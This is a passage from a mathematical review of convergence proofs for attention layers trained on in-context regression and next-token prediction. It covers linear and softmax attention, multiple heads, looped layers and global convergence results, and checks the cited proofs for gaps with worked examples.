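*Asymptotics of SGD in Sequence-Single Index Models and Single-Layer Attention Networks* (2025) comes closer to practice because training starts at a random point and takes noisy steps that use each sample once. The model learns a target that depends on a single direction in input space. This direction is the same for all sequences, whereas each regression prompt has a new hidden $w$.

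The assumption of unlimited data can also be dropped in some settings. *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions* (2025) proves that gradient flow brings one linear attention layer to zero error on a given training set if some setting of the weights fits the set perfectly. Large sets of regression prompts generally violate this condition. In the example, even the best layer has an error of $1.15$.

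For finite steps, *How Transformers Learn In-Context Recall Tasks?* (2025) shows that normalised gradient descent drives the population loss of a linear attention model to zero at an exponential rate on a task where the model must retrieve an item from its prompt. For noisy steps, the result with the most similar model is in *Convergence of stochastic gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (Nguegnang, Bah and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies deep linear networks, the class to which the proof above reduces the attention layer, and shows that stochastic gradient descent on a regularised squared loss almost surely converges to the set of points where the gradient is zero. That set can include saddle points, and ruling them out would still require an argument like the one showing that $a$ stays away from zero.

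## Convergence proofs for one linear attention layer trained to predict the next token

In a regression prompt the examples are independent of each other and only the query counts towards the loss. In a sequence every vector depends on the one before it, and the loss covers every position. This makes the averages over the data much harder to compute, so the first proofs, from 2024, use about the simplest process that still has something to learn:

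$$x_{t+1} = W x_t, \qquad W = \operatorname{diag}(\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d), \qquad |\lambda_j| = 1 .$$

The sequences have no noise, and each gets a new $W$ whose entries are independent random complex numbers of absolute value one. Multiplying by such a number is a rotation in the complex plane, so each coordinate turns by its own fixed angle at every step and keeps its size. An ideal learner would need only two tokens, because dividing the second by the first gives every $\lambda_j$ whose coordinate isn't zero.

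### Where the minimum lies

Sander, Giryes and colleagues (2024), in *How do Transformers Perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?*, looked for the minimum of the loss when every sequence starts with the all-ones vector. They gave the layer prepared tokens that already contain the current and the previous observation, and they forced every trainable block of the merged matrices to be a multiple of the identity. At the minimum only the two blocks that the construction uses affect the prediction. If the loss sums over all lengths $T$ from 2 to $T_{\max}$, their product is

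$$\eta^* = \frac{\sum_T T}{\sum_T \big(T^2 + (d-1)T\big)} \approx \frac{3}{2\,T_{\max}} \quad \text{for large } T_{\max}.$$

So the best such layer takes one gradient step from zero. But it isn't a very good predictor, because it sums the contributions of all pairs without dividing by their number. With long sequences, its prediction is on average about $\eta^* T$ times the correct one, and this factor is $0.75$ halfway through the longest sequence and $1.5$ at the end. Substituting $\eta^*$ into the loss gives about a quarter of the squared error of a layer that always predicts zero.

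This result describes the loss, not the training. It also says nothing about what happens if the blocks are free to become general matrices.

### The theorem about training

Zheng and colleagues took up both points. They kept the prepared tokens $(0, x_t, x_{t-1})$ but divided the attention sum at position $t$ by $t-1$. They drew the first token $x_1$ at random, and trained the merged matrices by gradient flow on the population loss from the start

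$$W^{KQ}(0) = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & a_0 I & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^{PV}(0) = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & b_0 I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

After this start the blocks are free to change, whereas Sander and colleagues constrained them throughout.

The theorem also needs a condition on the first token. Take up to four different coordinates of $x_1$, raise them to any powers and multiply them. If one of them appears only to the first power, the product must average to zero. In addition, the three moments

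$$\kappa_1 = \mathbb{E}[x_{1j}^4], \qquad \kappa_2 = \mathbb{E}[x_{1j}^6], \qquad \kappa_3 = \sum_{r \ne j} \mathbb{E}[x_{1j}^2 x_{1r}^4]$$

must be finite and the same for every coordinate $j$. A Gaussian first token with independent coordinates of equal variance satisfies this. Theorem 4.1 then says that the matrices keep their initial form, with $a_0$ and $b_0$ replaced by limits whose product is

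$$ab = \frac{(T-2)\,\kappa_1}{(T-2)\,\kappa_2 + h\,\kappa_3}, \qquad h = 1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{T-2},$$

where $T$ is the length of the training sequences. At position $t$, the trained layer takes one gradient step from $W = 0$ on the squared error over the $t-1$ pairs seen so far, with step size $ab/(t-1)$. This is the construction of von Oswald and colleagues with a step that shrinks as the sequence gets longer.

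The theorem settles whether training converges for this layer, but it assumes a starting point that already contains much of the solution, as it did for regression prompts. If $a_0$ and $b_0$ are not zero, the initial layer already is the construction, with step size $a_0b_0/(t-1)$, and training only has to adjust the size and possibly the sign of one number. Zheng and colleagues leave the standard Gaussian initialisation to future work.

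### How training reduces to two numbers

When only $a$ and $b$ are non-zero, coordinate $j$ of the prediction at position $t$ is

$$\hat y_{t,j} = ab\,x_{1j}^2\; x_{t+1,j} \;+\; \frac{ab}{t-1}\sum_{r\neq j}\sum_{i=1}^{t-1} \lambda_j^{\,i}\lambda_r^{\,t-i}\, x_{1j}\,x_{1r}^2 .$$

The first term is the correct answer multiplied by $ab\,x_{1j}^2$. The second is interference from the other coordinates. It averages to zero because the angles are independent, and its mean square shrinks like $1/t$. Squaring the error, averaging and summing over positions gives a loss per coordinate of $\tfrac12 c_1 (ab)^2 - c_2\, ab$ plus a constant, with

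$$c_1 = (T-2)\,\kappa_2 + h\,\kappa_3, \qquad c_2 = (T-2)\,\kappa_1 .$$

Zheng and colleagues derive the corresponding gradient flow from the full matrices:

$$\dot a = b\,(c_2 - c_1 ab), \qquad \dot b = a\,(c_2 - c_1 ab).$$

The same two equations describe gradient flow on the surrogate loss

$$\tilde\ell(a,b) = \frac{1}{2c_1}\,(c_2 - c_1 ab)^2 ,$$

which is the loss per coordinate shifted so that its minimum is zero. The minima are the points with $ab = c_2/c_1$, which is the limit in the theorem.

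The reduction to two numbers is valid only if the off-diagonal entries have zero gradient. The moment condition is meant to ensure this, but the proof has a gap. Zheng and colleagues state that independent coordinates with mean zero and finite moments are enough. However, their gradient for $W^{PV}$ contains an off-diagonal term proportional to $\mathbb{E}[x_{1j}^3x_{1l}^3]$, which they set to zero although their condition doesn't guarantee it. The term vanishes for symmetric distributions such as the Gaussian, but not if, for example, each coordinate is $2$ with probability one third and $-1$ otherwise, which gives a mean of zero but a third moment of $2$. With such a first token, the gradient flow would leave the diagonal form.

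### A start from which training never arrives

To prove convergence, Zheng and colleagues use the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality, as Zhang and colleagues did for regression prompts. Since $\tilde\ell$ has minimum value zero, squaring the two derivatives gives

$$\Big(\frac{\partial\tilde\ell}{\partial a}\Big)^2 + \Big(\frac{\partial\tilde\ell}{\partial b}\Big)^2 = (a^2+b^2)(c_2 - c_1ab)^2 = 2c_1\,(a^2+b^2)\,\tilde\ell .$$

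In the appendix they conclude directly from this inequality that the flow reaches a global minimum. But the factor $a^2+b^2$ varies, and they don't show that it stays above some positive number. At $a=b=0$ both sides are zero even though $\tilde\ell$ is still $c_2^2/(2c_1)$, so the inequality gives no information there.

One can settle whether this matters from the paper's own equations. (What follows is a derivation from them, not a result that Zheng and colleagues state.) The surrogate loss has the same form as the earlier two-number example, so $a^2 - b^2$ is again conserved (the equations give $a\dot a = b\dot b$). Adding the two equations gives

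$$\frac{d}{d\tau}(a+b) = (a+b)(c_2 - c_1 ab),$$

so if training starts with $a_0 = -b_0$, the sum stays zero forever. On that line $\dot a = -a\,(c_2 + c_1a^2)$, and both numbers shrink to zero. The flow ends at the saddle point, where the layer predicts zero for every sequence. The theorem puts no condition on $a_0$ and $b_0$, so as written it is false for these starts.

This is easy to repair. If $a_0^2 \neq b_0^2$, then $a^2+b^2$ never falls below $|a_0^2 - b_0^2|$, so the inequality gives convergence. If $a_0 = b_0 \neq 0$, the two numbers stay equal and move steadily to $\pm\sqrt{c_2/c_1}$. Every start off the line $a=-b$ therefore converges. The exception matters little in practice, because two independent Gaussian numbers fall on that line with probability zero, and any small disturbance away from it grows near the saddle.

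As before, the member of the rescaling family that training reaches depends on the starting point. For Gaussian first tokens with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.5$, dimension $d = 5$ and length $T = 100$, the starting points $(0.1, 0.1)$ and $(2, 2)$ both lead to about $(0.88, 0.88)$, and $(0.5, 1.5)$ leads to about $(0.51, 1.50)$. The product of the two coordinates is $0.77$ at both endpoints. The starting point $(0.1, -0.1)$ leads to $(0, 0)$.

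### Reaching the construction and still failing at the task

For a Gaussian first token, $\kappa_1 = 3\sigma^4$ and $\kappa_2 = 15\sigma^6$. The term with $\kappa_3$ goes to zero as the training sequences get longer, so $ab$ tends to $1/(5\sigma^2)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ the limit is $0.8$, close to the value of $0.77$ at $T=100$.

Substituting this into the formula for the prediction shows that, on a long test sequence, the interference dies out and coordinate $j$ of the prediction approaches $0.8\,x_{1j}^2$ times the correct value. The average of $x_{1j}^2$ is $0.25$, so on average the layer predicts one fifth of the true next token. Zheng and colleagues prove this for every $\sigma$ in the limit of long training sequences, and for every length of the test sequence. So even a layer that has converged exactly to the mesa-optimizer predicts the next token incorrectly on the data it trained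 on, and more context doesn't correct the error.

The figure of one fifth understates how well the layer predicts, because it averages ratios in which tiny coordinates count as much as large ones, while the layer minimises squared error and so fits the large coordinates best. Its mean squared error for long sequences is $\sigma^2 - \kappa_1^2/\kappa_2 = 0.4\,\sigma^2$, compared with $\sigma^2$ for a layer that always outputs zero. This 60 per cent reduction is still far from solving the problem, which is noiseless and determined by two tokens.

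The layer fails because the coordinates never change size. In every sequence, direction $j$ keeps the variance $x_{1j}^2$ it got from the first token, while the step size is the same for all sequences. That step size is right only where $x_{1j}^2 = 5\sigma^2$. The layer that Zhang and colleagues trained on regression prompts with random covariances failed in the same way. The formula for the step size is also the same, since $\kappa_1/\kappa_2$ is $\mathbb{E}[v^2]/\mathbb{E}[v^3]$ for the variance $v = x_{1j}^2$.

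With regression prompts, one step of gradient descent is enough for Gaussian inputs only if all prompts share one covariance. Here, the variances change from sequence to sequence. Zheng and colleagues take this result as a sign that in-context learning from autoregressive training differs from in-context learning from regression prompts, but much of the difference seems to come from the changing variances and not from next-token prediction as such.

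The same mesa-optimizer predicts perfectly from the second token on if $x_1$ has a single non-zero coordinate, chosen at random and equal to $c$ or $-c$. In that case, $\kappa_1 = c^4/d$, $\kappa_2 = c^6/d$ and $\kappa_3 = 0$, so $ab = 1/c^2$. The factor $ab\,x_{1j}^2$ therefore equals 1 in the non-zero coordinate, and the other coordinates are zero, so they cause no interference.

Zheng and colleagues also give a necessary and sufficient condition for success with long sequences. It amounts to all non-zero coordinates of $x_1$ having the same absolute value, $\sqrt{\kappa_2/\kappa_1}$. For example, independent random signs satisfy the condition for almost every $W$. They note that most common distributions don't satisfy it, and suggest more complex architectures as a remedy.

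### When the construction is not the endpoint

The all-ones first token of Sander and colleagues violates the moment condition, since nothing averages to zero. Zheng and colleagues analysed it in two ways. First they masked the gradients, setting the off-diagonal ones in the two active blocks to zero throughout training. The flow then reaches the construction, with

$$ab = \frac{T-2}{T-2 + (d-1)\,h} ,$$

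which is about $0.83$ for $d=5$ and $T=100$ and tends to one for long sequences. All coordinates have size one, so this mesa-optimizer would eventually predict correctly.

Without the mask, the limit of the flow doesn't have the form of the construction (Proposition 4.2). At any weights of that form with non-zero $a$ and $b$, the gradient with respect to each off-diagonal entry of the active block of $W^{PV}$ is $a^2 b\,h$, which isn't zero, so the flow can't stop there. The earlier landscape result, that the plain gradient step is the minimum, therefore holds only among layers whose blocks are multiples of the identity. Once that restriction is removed, the plain gradient step isn't a stationary point.

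Nobody has proved where gradient flow goes instead. In simulations, the two active blocks became full matrices with strong diagonals, and all other relevant blocks went to zero. Zheng and colleagues interpret this as a form of preconditioned gradient descent, by analogy with regression prompts whose inputs have unequal variances. The departure from the construction may be small for long sequences, because the off-diagonal gradient grows only like $\log T$ while the curvature that holds these entries near zero grows like $T$. This is a rough estimate, not a theorem.

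### What the simulations add

Zheng and colleagues trained on 10,000 sequences of length 100 in five dimensions, for 200 epochs of plain gradient descent, and tested on another 10,000. They used Gaussian first tokens with $\sigma = 0.5$, $1$ and $2$, sparse first tokens with $c = 0.5$, $1$ and $2$, and three diagonal initializations: $(0.1, 0.1)$, $(0.5, 1.5)$ and $(2, 2)$. In all cases $ab$ converged to the predicted value, and the predictions behaved as described above. A run with sequences of only five tokens, where the $\kappa_3$ term is large, also agreed with the formula. None of the three initializations is near the line $a = -b$, so the simulations did not test the exception.

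The theorem doesn't cover these runs, which use a finite dataset and finite steps. The steps had to be small, with a size of $0.001$ for $\sigma = 0.5$ and $0.000002$ for $\sigma = 2$. This decrease is expected when the curvature of the loss depends on sixth moments.

The more informative runs started from Gaussian weights with standard deviations of $0.001$, $0.01$ and $0.1$, so no block was zero at the start. For both kinds of first token, the trained matrices again had the diagonal structure of the construction, and the test results were the same as before. This is the paper's best evidence that training finds the right blocks by itself. The diagonal entries differed between dimensions, which Zheng and colleagues describe as gradient descent with a separate learning rate for each dimension, so the weights don't match the construction by the strict standard of equality up to rescaling.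 In long sequences, the prediction depends mainly on the product of the two entries for each coordinate, which may be why the test results hardly changed. All runs used a single random seed and five dimensions, so they don't show how reliably this happens.

Sander and colleagues tested general orthogonal matrices $W$, which don't commute, and unrestricted weights. They trained one to six linear attention layers on prepared tokens with Adam, and compared them with the same number of gradient descent steps at a well-tuned step size. The shallow networks were competitive, but beyond three layers gradient descent had errors that were smaller by orders of magnitude, even though the deeper networks could in principle have carried out the same algorithm.

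### If the layer has to work with plain tokens

The results so far all assume tokens that already pair each observation with the one before. Sander and colleagues note that a softmax attention layer with two heads can build such tokens to any accuracy, but they consider it a strong assumption that an earlier layer does so. They therefore also studied a layer that receives the plain observations. This layer has $H$ linear heads with diagonal weights, trainable position weights that multiply the attention scores, and no residual connection. It uses the second-to-last token as the query.

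The best solution for this layer computes $\lambda$ directly rather than by gradient descent. Sander and colleagues prove that the loss can be zero only if there are at least $d$ heads and the position weights select the last token. The layer then estimates $\lambda$ by multiplying the last token by the complex conjugate of the one before. For numbers of absolute value one, this is the same as division, so two tokens are enough to find $\lambda$ exactly. If the $\lambda_j$ come in conjugate pairs, so that $W$ describes real rotations, half as many heads suffice, and the layer can use the trigonometric identity $2\cos\theta\,R_\theta - I = R_{2\theta}$, where $R_\theta$ is a rotation by $\theta$.

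Sander and colleagues give a partial answer to whether training reaches the constructed solution. Let $A$ and $B$ be the matrices that collect the diagonal weights of all heads. With the position weights fixed at their optimal values, the loss is proportional to $\lVert B^\top A - I\rVert_F^2$. This is the loss of a two-layer linear network, so an earlier theorem by Nguegnang, Rauhut and Terstiege implies that gradient flow converges to a global minimum from almost every initialization. When the position weights are trained too, convergence is an open problem even for the shortest sequences. Sander and colleagues prove it only for one head and one dimension, where the loss is $(pab - 1)^2$, and only if $|pab - 1| < 1$ at the start, meaning that the initial loss is lower than that of a layer that always outputs zero. In their experiments with ten dimensions, ten heads and random initial weights,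 the loss became arbitrarily small and the weights matched the theory.

With the same process and the same loss, training leads to a gradient step when the tokens are prepared and to exact division when they are plain. A proof that training reaches the construction on prepared tokens therefore doesn't apply to a layer that sees the raw sequence.

### Series with noise and a longer memory

A noiseless rotation is a poor model of most real sequences. Sander and colleagues defend it with a test on *Moby Dick*. They split the text's GPT-2 embeddings into five-token windows, fitted a linear process to each, and counted the windows with a noticeable error. Shuffling the tokens made such windows four times as common. This test is weak support because a linear map in 1,280 dimensions can fit almost any five-token window unless a token repeats with different neighbours.

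In *Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the standard model of time-series statistics, in which each number is a fixed linear combination of the previous $p$ numbers plus Gaussian noise. They also prepared the tokens so that each contains a window of $p+1$ consecutive values. Their analysis considers the best possible weights for one linear attention layer and does not cover training. Even with those weights, the layer's expected squared error is strictly larger than that of the best linear predictor for every finite context length $n$. For Gaussian series, the gap shrinks like $1/n$.

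The cause is visible in the simplest case, $p = 1$, where the best forecast is a constant times the last value. The layer can only output products of three observations, so it has to multiply the last value by an average over the context, such as the mean square. That average varies between sequences, which adds an error of order $1/n$. More layers help, but Zhou and colleagues show that even a multilayer model never beats the linear predictor. When the layer uses its own forecasts as inputs to predict further ahead, they collapse exponentially to the mean.

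This is compatible with the one-fifth result, in which the error remains however long the context is, because the two results use different data. In a stable noisy series, the influence of the starting value fades, and with fixed coefficients the long-run covariance is always the same, so the layer can store the right correction in its weights. In the rotating sequences of Zheng and colleagues, the first token's influence never fades, so each sequence has its own covariance and no fixed matrix can correct for all of them.

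## Convergence results for softmax attention, several heads and several layers

The models in the last two sections had one layer, with a single attention head and no softmax. Since 2023, theorists have studied models with softmax, several heads or several layers, usually adding one of these at a time and simplifying something else. Many of these models also provably converge, but some converge to something other than a mesa-optimizer. Which solution they reach depends on the training data as well as the architecture.

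### One softmax head

Suppose the value matrix of a softmax layer returns the labels, and let $B$ be the input block of the merged key-query matrix. The layer then predicts

$$\hat y = \sum_i p_i\, y_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\exp(x_i^\top B x_q)}{\sum_j \exp(x_j^\top B x_q)} .$$

The prediction is therefore a weighted mean of the labels.

Huang, Cheng and Liang (2023), in *In-Context Convergence of Transformers*, proved that gradient descent with finite steps converges for this layer when every input is one of $K$ orthonormal feature vectors $v_1, \dots, v_K$. The hidden weight vector $w$ changes from prompt to prompt, as before. They fixed the value matrix and trained only $B$, starting from zero, on the population loss. If the prompts are long and the features are roughly equally common, the loss comes within $\epsilon$ of its minimum after a number of steps polynomial in $K$ and $1/\epsilon$.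 By then, a query $v_k$ attends almost only to the examples whose input is also $v_k$.

Training happens in two phases. Attention to matching examples first rises to a constant level, and then the error falls towards its minimum. If one feature dominates the prompts, the layer learns to answer queries about that feature in one phase, while the rare features take four phases and many more steps.

For example, a prompt might have inputs $v_1, v_1, v_2, v_3$ and labels $6, 6, -1, 5$. Before training, the layer averages all four labels and outputs $4$ for every query. The trained layer correctly outputs $6$ for $v_1$ and $-1$ for $v_2$. One gradient step of size $\eta$ from zero would give $3\eta$ and $-\eta/4$, so it would need $\eta = 2$ to be correct for $v_1$ and $\eta = 4$ for $v_2$. The softmax avoids this because it divides by the number of matching examples.

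Least squares gives the same correct answers as the trained layer here, since with orthonormal inputs it averages the labels at each feature. The two differ on the query $2v_1$, which never occurs in training. A fitted linear model predicts $12$, but the layer outputs a weighted mean of the labels, which can't exceed $6$. The layer has learned to look up matching inputs and has no linear model to apply to other queries.

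*Softmax > Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) shows that, for classification prompts with inputs of length one, a softmax layer can carry out one step of kernel gradient descent. This is gradient descent on a model whose features measure similarity to other inputs, here by a Gaussian function of the distance. The lookup can therefore be read more generously as a gradient step with a very narrow Gaussian. But the step size in this construction depends on the query as well as the examples, so the layer doesn't fit one model to the prompt and then apply it to any query, and it is a mesa-optimizer only in a loose sense.

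With Gaussian inputs, the same architecture can take an ordinary gradient step. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* relies on an earlier observation that the softmax average over very many Gaussian tokens is a linear function of the query. The same calculation works for the labels. If the inputs have covariance $\Lambda$, the labels are $w^\top x_i$, and $a = Bx_q$, then the prediction for a long prompt approaches

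$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[w^\top x\; e^{a^\top x}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{a^\top x}\big]} = w^\top \Lambda a = w^\top \Lambda B x_q .$$

A linear layer with the same $B$ has the same limit, which is the correct answer when $B = \Lambda^{-1}$. So for infinitely long Gaussian prompts, the softmax makes no difference, and the layer takes one preconditioned gradient step.

With prompts of realistic length, however, a few large scores can dominate the sum after exponentiation. When $\Lambda = B = I$ and the inputs are five-dimensional, the scores for a typical query have variance $5$, and a standard estimate puts the effective number of examples at $N e^{-5}$. For $N = 20$ this is below one, so a single example largely determines the answer. Using smaller scores and a larger output weight avoids this but introduces a different error.

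### Several heads

For small scores $s_i$ with mean $\bar s$, the softmax weights are approximately $\frac1N(1 + s_i - \bar s)$. With $s_i = \beta\, x_i^\top x_q$ and output weight $u$, one head therefore computes about

$$u\,\bar y \;+\; \frac{u\beta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i - \bar x)^\top x_q ,$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages over the prompt. The sum is a gradient step of size $u\beta$ on centred inputs. The term $u\bar y$ is noise. In the five-dimensional example with $20$ examples, choosing $\beta = 0.1$ and $u = 10$ gives it a variance of $25$, while always answering zero would give an error of only $5$.

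A second head with weights $-u$ and $-\beta$ cancels the noise and doubles the gradient step. For the pairs $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$ from the first section, with query $3$, $\beta = 0.1$ and $u = 20$, the two heads average the labels to $3.149$ and $2.851$. Twenty times the difference is $5.96$, and the correct answer is $6$. Two softmax heads can thus closely approximate a gradient step that a single head carries out poorly.

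*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) analyses the training dynamics of two softmax heads after simplifying and reparametrising the model. It describes the trained layer as a sum of kernel regressors, which predict by averaging labels, weighted by the similarity of their inputs. A separate theorem addresses how well the layer approximates its target algorithm, whether it is optimal, and how its error compares with the best possible predictor's. The paper also covers inputs with unequal variances and prompts with several tasks.

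*Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) proves a stronger convergence theorem for prompts that contain several regression problems at once. The inputs are Gaussian, and the noisy labels have several components that split into independent tasks after a fixed rotation. The key and query matrices stay separate, whereas earlier convergence proofs merged them, and all weights are trained by gradient flow on the population loss. The proof requires at least as many heads as tasks. It also requires a special initialization, in which each head's key and query matrices are equal and its weights are already aligned with the directions that define the tasks.

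Training then passes through three phases. During a warm-up, the loss falls slowly while each head begins to specialize slightly in one task. The loss then drops abruptly when each head specializes fully in its task and the heads stop interfering with each other. Finally, the weights converge. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with three heads, three tasks, $30$-dimensional inputs and $100$ examples. In this setup, the starting weights determine which head learns which task.

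At the limit, each head is the best possible single head for its task. When the tasks are equally difficult and there are as many heads as tasks, the error is within a constant factor of the lowest this architecture can reach, while the best single head's error is larger by a factor equal to the number of heads. The expansion above indicates that such a head approximates a gradient step when its scores are small. The result of Chen and colleagues is therefore much closer to a mesa-optimizer than the lookup result is, but training does not have to find the task directions by itself.

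### Several gradient steps

One gradient step leaves an error of about $1.15$ in the five-dimensional example. More steps reduce it, and a looped transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly, is the simplest way to take them. *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues, 2024) analyses a linear layer looped $m$ times on noiseless regression prompts, with most of the weights fixed and only a preconditioner $A$ and a vector $u$ left free. At the global minimum $u$ is zero, so the network takes exactly $m$ preconditioned gradient steps, and for long prompts $A$ is close to $\Lambda^{-1}$.

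The benefit of a second pass can be calculated for the five-dimensional example with $N=20$. If $A = aI$, two passes leave the error

$$5\,(1 - 4a + 7.8\,a^2 - 8.04\,a^3 + 3.49\,a^4),$$

which uses the average powers of the prompt's covariance matrix. The minimum is about $0.50$, at $a \approx 0.74$, so the second pass more than halves the error. For infinitely long prompts with a fixed covariance it would add nothing, because one step with $\Lambda^{-1}$ is already exact.

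Gatmiry and colleagues prove convergence only for isotropic inputs and with $u = 0$ from the start. Under these conditions, gradient flow reaches a loss close to the minimum, with $A$ close to its optimal value. Their proof generalises the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality by raising the excess loss to the power $(2m-1)/m$. For example, with an infinitely long prompt and one-dimensional inputs of variance one, the loss is $(1-a)^{2m}$ and its squared derivative is $4m^2 (1-a)^{4m-2}$, which is $4m^2$ times the loss raised to that power. For one pass ($m = 1$) the exponent is one and the loss falls exponentially. For two passes the exponent is $3/2$, which guarantees only a decrease like $1/t^2$.

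The theorem applies only to extremely long prompts. It requires $8md^2/\sqrt N \le 2^{-2m}$, so for two passes and five dimensions it needs at least $41$ million examples per prompt. Its bound on the distance between $A$ and $\Lambda^{-1}$ has a relative size of $8\,(8md^2/\sqrt N)^{1/(2m)}$, which in the same case falls below one only beyond $2.7$ trillion examples. These numbers reflect how loose the proof is, since the calculation above shows a clear gain from looping with $20$ examples.

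*Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) criticises the loss bound for the same reason. A single gradient step achieves an error of order $d^2/N$, while Gatmiry and colleagues guarantee only $8md^2\,2^{2m}/\sqrt N$ for several steps, which is always worse. A new analysis of gradient flow on $A$ fixes this. With two or more passes, the looped network's minimum loss is asymptotically lower than that of one layer, and it becomes arbitrarily small if the number of passes grows at least like $\log d$. *Bypassing the Exponential Dependency* (2024) shows that for well-conditioned examples, a looped network can reduce the error exponentially in the number of passes without needing exponentially many examples. That result covers only what the network can express, not how it trains.

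The 2025 paper is mainly about a transformer that uses chain of thought, meaning it writes each intermediate result into its output and reads it back. The network has to output the fitted weight vector, whereas the earlier models only predicted a label. Each new token can hold the weights after one more gradient step, so a single layer can take many steps in succession. Training with a teacher's intermediate steps as targets amounts to showing the network the algorithm. A network that learns to follow those steps is weaker evidence for spontaneous mesa-optimization than one trained only on correct labels.

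### Two layers that must first copy tokens

On plain sequences, the constructed gradient step needs a copying layer before it. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) proved in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* that training can create such a layer for sequences of discrete symbols. Each symbol depends on certain earlier ones, and the gradient of the first attention layer encodes which ones. When each symbol depends only on its predecessor, the first layer learns to copy the previous symbol into the current token. The second layer then finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and returns what followed, a mechanism called an induction head.

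An induction head is similar to the gradient step from the first section. If each symbol is a one-hot vector, the dot product of two symbols is one when they match and zero otherwise. After one gradient step from zero on the next-token loss, the prediction is the sum of the successors of all earlier matches, multiplied by the step size $\eta$. In the sequence $a, b, a, c, a$, this is $\eta(b + c)$. An induction head with softmax attention instead divides the sum by the number of matches, so it predicts $b$ and $c$ with probability one half each. It therefore has the same form as the construction, but with a step size that depends on the prompt.

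*Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* notes in its review that the theorem assumes the layers are trained one at a time. The proof therefore doesn't show that both layers would emerge from normal training, where the first layer's gradient depends on how the second layer uses its output, and the second layer is useless until the first has learned to copy.

### Convergence theorems that do not identify an algorithm

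*Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* removes this restriction. Its main theorem covers training any number of softmax layers simultaneously on finite data. When the initial weights are small and Gaussian, the excess error falls exponentially with the number of training steps, down to a remainder of order $1/n$ for $n$ training examples, and this bound doesn't get worse with depth.

Goel, Soltanolkotabi and Bartlett achieved this by changing the optimizer. Their algorithm, Hera-PSD, rescales each layer's weights by the covariance of the tokens entering that layer. In these coordinates, the loss is approximately the squared distance between a sum of matrix products and a fixed target matrix, which is much easier to analyse. Here the training algorithm does the preconditioning as it adjusts the weights, whereas in the earlier sections a trained layer applied it to the examples in a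 prompt.

The result doesn't concern in-context learning, because a single linear map generates all the labels, the network stores that map in its weights, and the input doesn't include the labels. The target also has to satisfy a symmetry and positivity condition. In a test on forecasting a nonlinear system, Hera-PSD's test error was $87.7$ per cent lower than AdamW's after the same number of iterations, and the error of a simpler variant without a guarantee was $98.1$ per cent lower. These differences make it doubtful that a theorem about the modified optimizer carries over to the usual one.

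Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models* that one softmax layer recovers the weights of a fixed teacher network, with an error that falls like $1/T$ after $T$ steps. The layer's attention depends only on token positions, so every prompt gets the same attention weights. Training again reaches a global minimum but does not produce an algorithm that learns from the prompt.

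The most general architecture appears in *Global Convergence in Training Large-Scale Transformers* (Gao, Cao and colleagues, 2024). They train attention and feed-forward layers together by gradient flow with weight decay, a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights. The target can be any bounded function of the prompt that doesn't change too abruptly. They treat the heads as particles and follow the distribution of these particles as the width $M$ and the depth $D$ grow, a technique known as mean-field analysis. After long enough training, the expected squared error is at most

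$$\epsilon + C_1\Big(\frac1D + \sqrt{\frac{\delta + \log(D+1)}{M}}\Big) + C_2\lambda$$

with probability at least $1 - 3e^{-\delta}$. A wide and deep network with little weight decay therefore gets close to zero error.

This bound restricts what function the network computes, at least on typical prompts. For noiseless regression with more examples than dimensions, only the least-squares prediction has zero error. One gradient step leaves a substantial error on short prompts, so a network with almost no error can't be taking just one. But it could be taking fifty, using a faster method such as Newton's, or evaluating a formula without iterating. The proof assumes that either the attention layers or the feed-forward layers can approximate arbitrary continuous functions. This implies that the loss can still fall wherever it is high, so the proof doesn't require an analysis of what each head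 computes.

To prove the guarantee, Gao and colleagues also assume that the distribution of the weights converges, that the weights stay bounded, and that the final distribution is spread widely enough. They give informal reasons for these conditions but leave verifying them to later work. The constant $C_1$ can grow with training time, possibly exponentially.

### Training on the output of another algorithm

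Two results of May 2026 train a layer to imitate an update rule, so the target is known to be an algorithm from the start. In *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, the prompt contains examples with labels $y_i = \pm 1$ and a current weight vector $\theta$. One softmax layer has to output the weight vector after one step of plain gradient descent on the exponential loss $L(\theta) = \frac1n\sum_i e^{-\theta^\top z_i}$, where $z_i = y_i x_i$. The layer learns *normalised* gradient descent instead, which divides the gradient by the loss:

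$$-\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{L(\theta)} = \sum_i \frac{e^{-\theta^\top z_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\theta^\top z_j}}\; z_i .$$

The right-hand side is a softmax average with scores $-\theta^\top z_i$, so the layer can compute it exactly.

The theorem covers gradient descent with finite steps on the population loss, for Gaussian inputs of variance $\sigma^2$ and prompts of at least on the order of $d^2$ examples. Both merged matrices start at zero and train freely. By symmetry, only two numbers change during training, one that scales the output and one that scales the scores. They converge exponentially to values near $\alpha e^{\sigma^2/2}$ and $1$, respectively, where $\alpha$ is the teacher's step size. The theorem doesn't need to impose zero blocks, so its starting point is less artificial than those of most theorems in this area.

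Zhang and Cao, who proved this result, suggest that transformers may discover algorithms other than the one they are taught. A less remarkable explanation is that a softmax layer always divides by the sum of its exponentials, so it can't output the unnormalised step. On the training prompts the difference hardly matters, because $\theta$ is a random unit vector and $L(\theta)$ is nearly always close to $e^{\sigma^2/2}$. The layer's output scale absorbs that constant.

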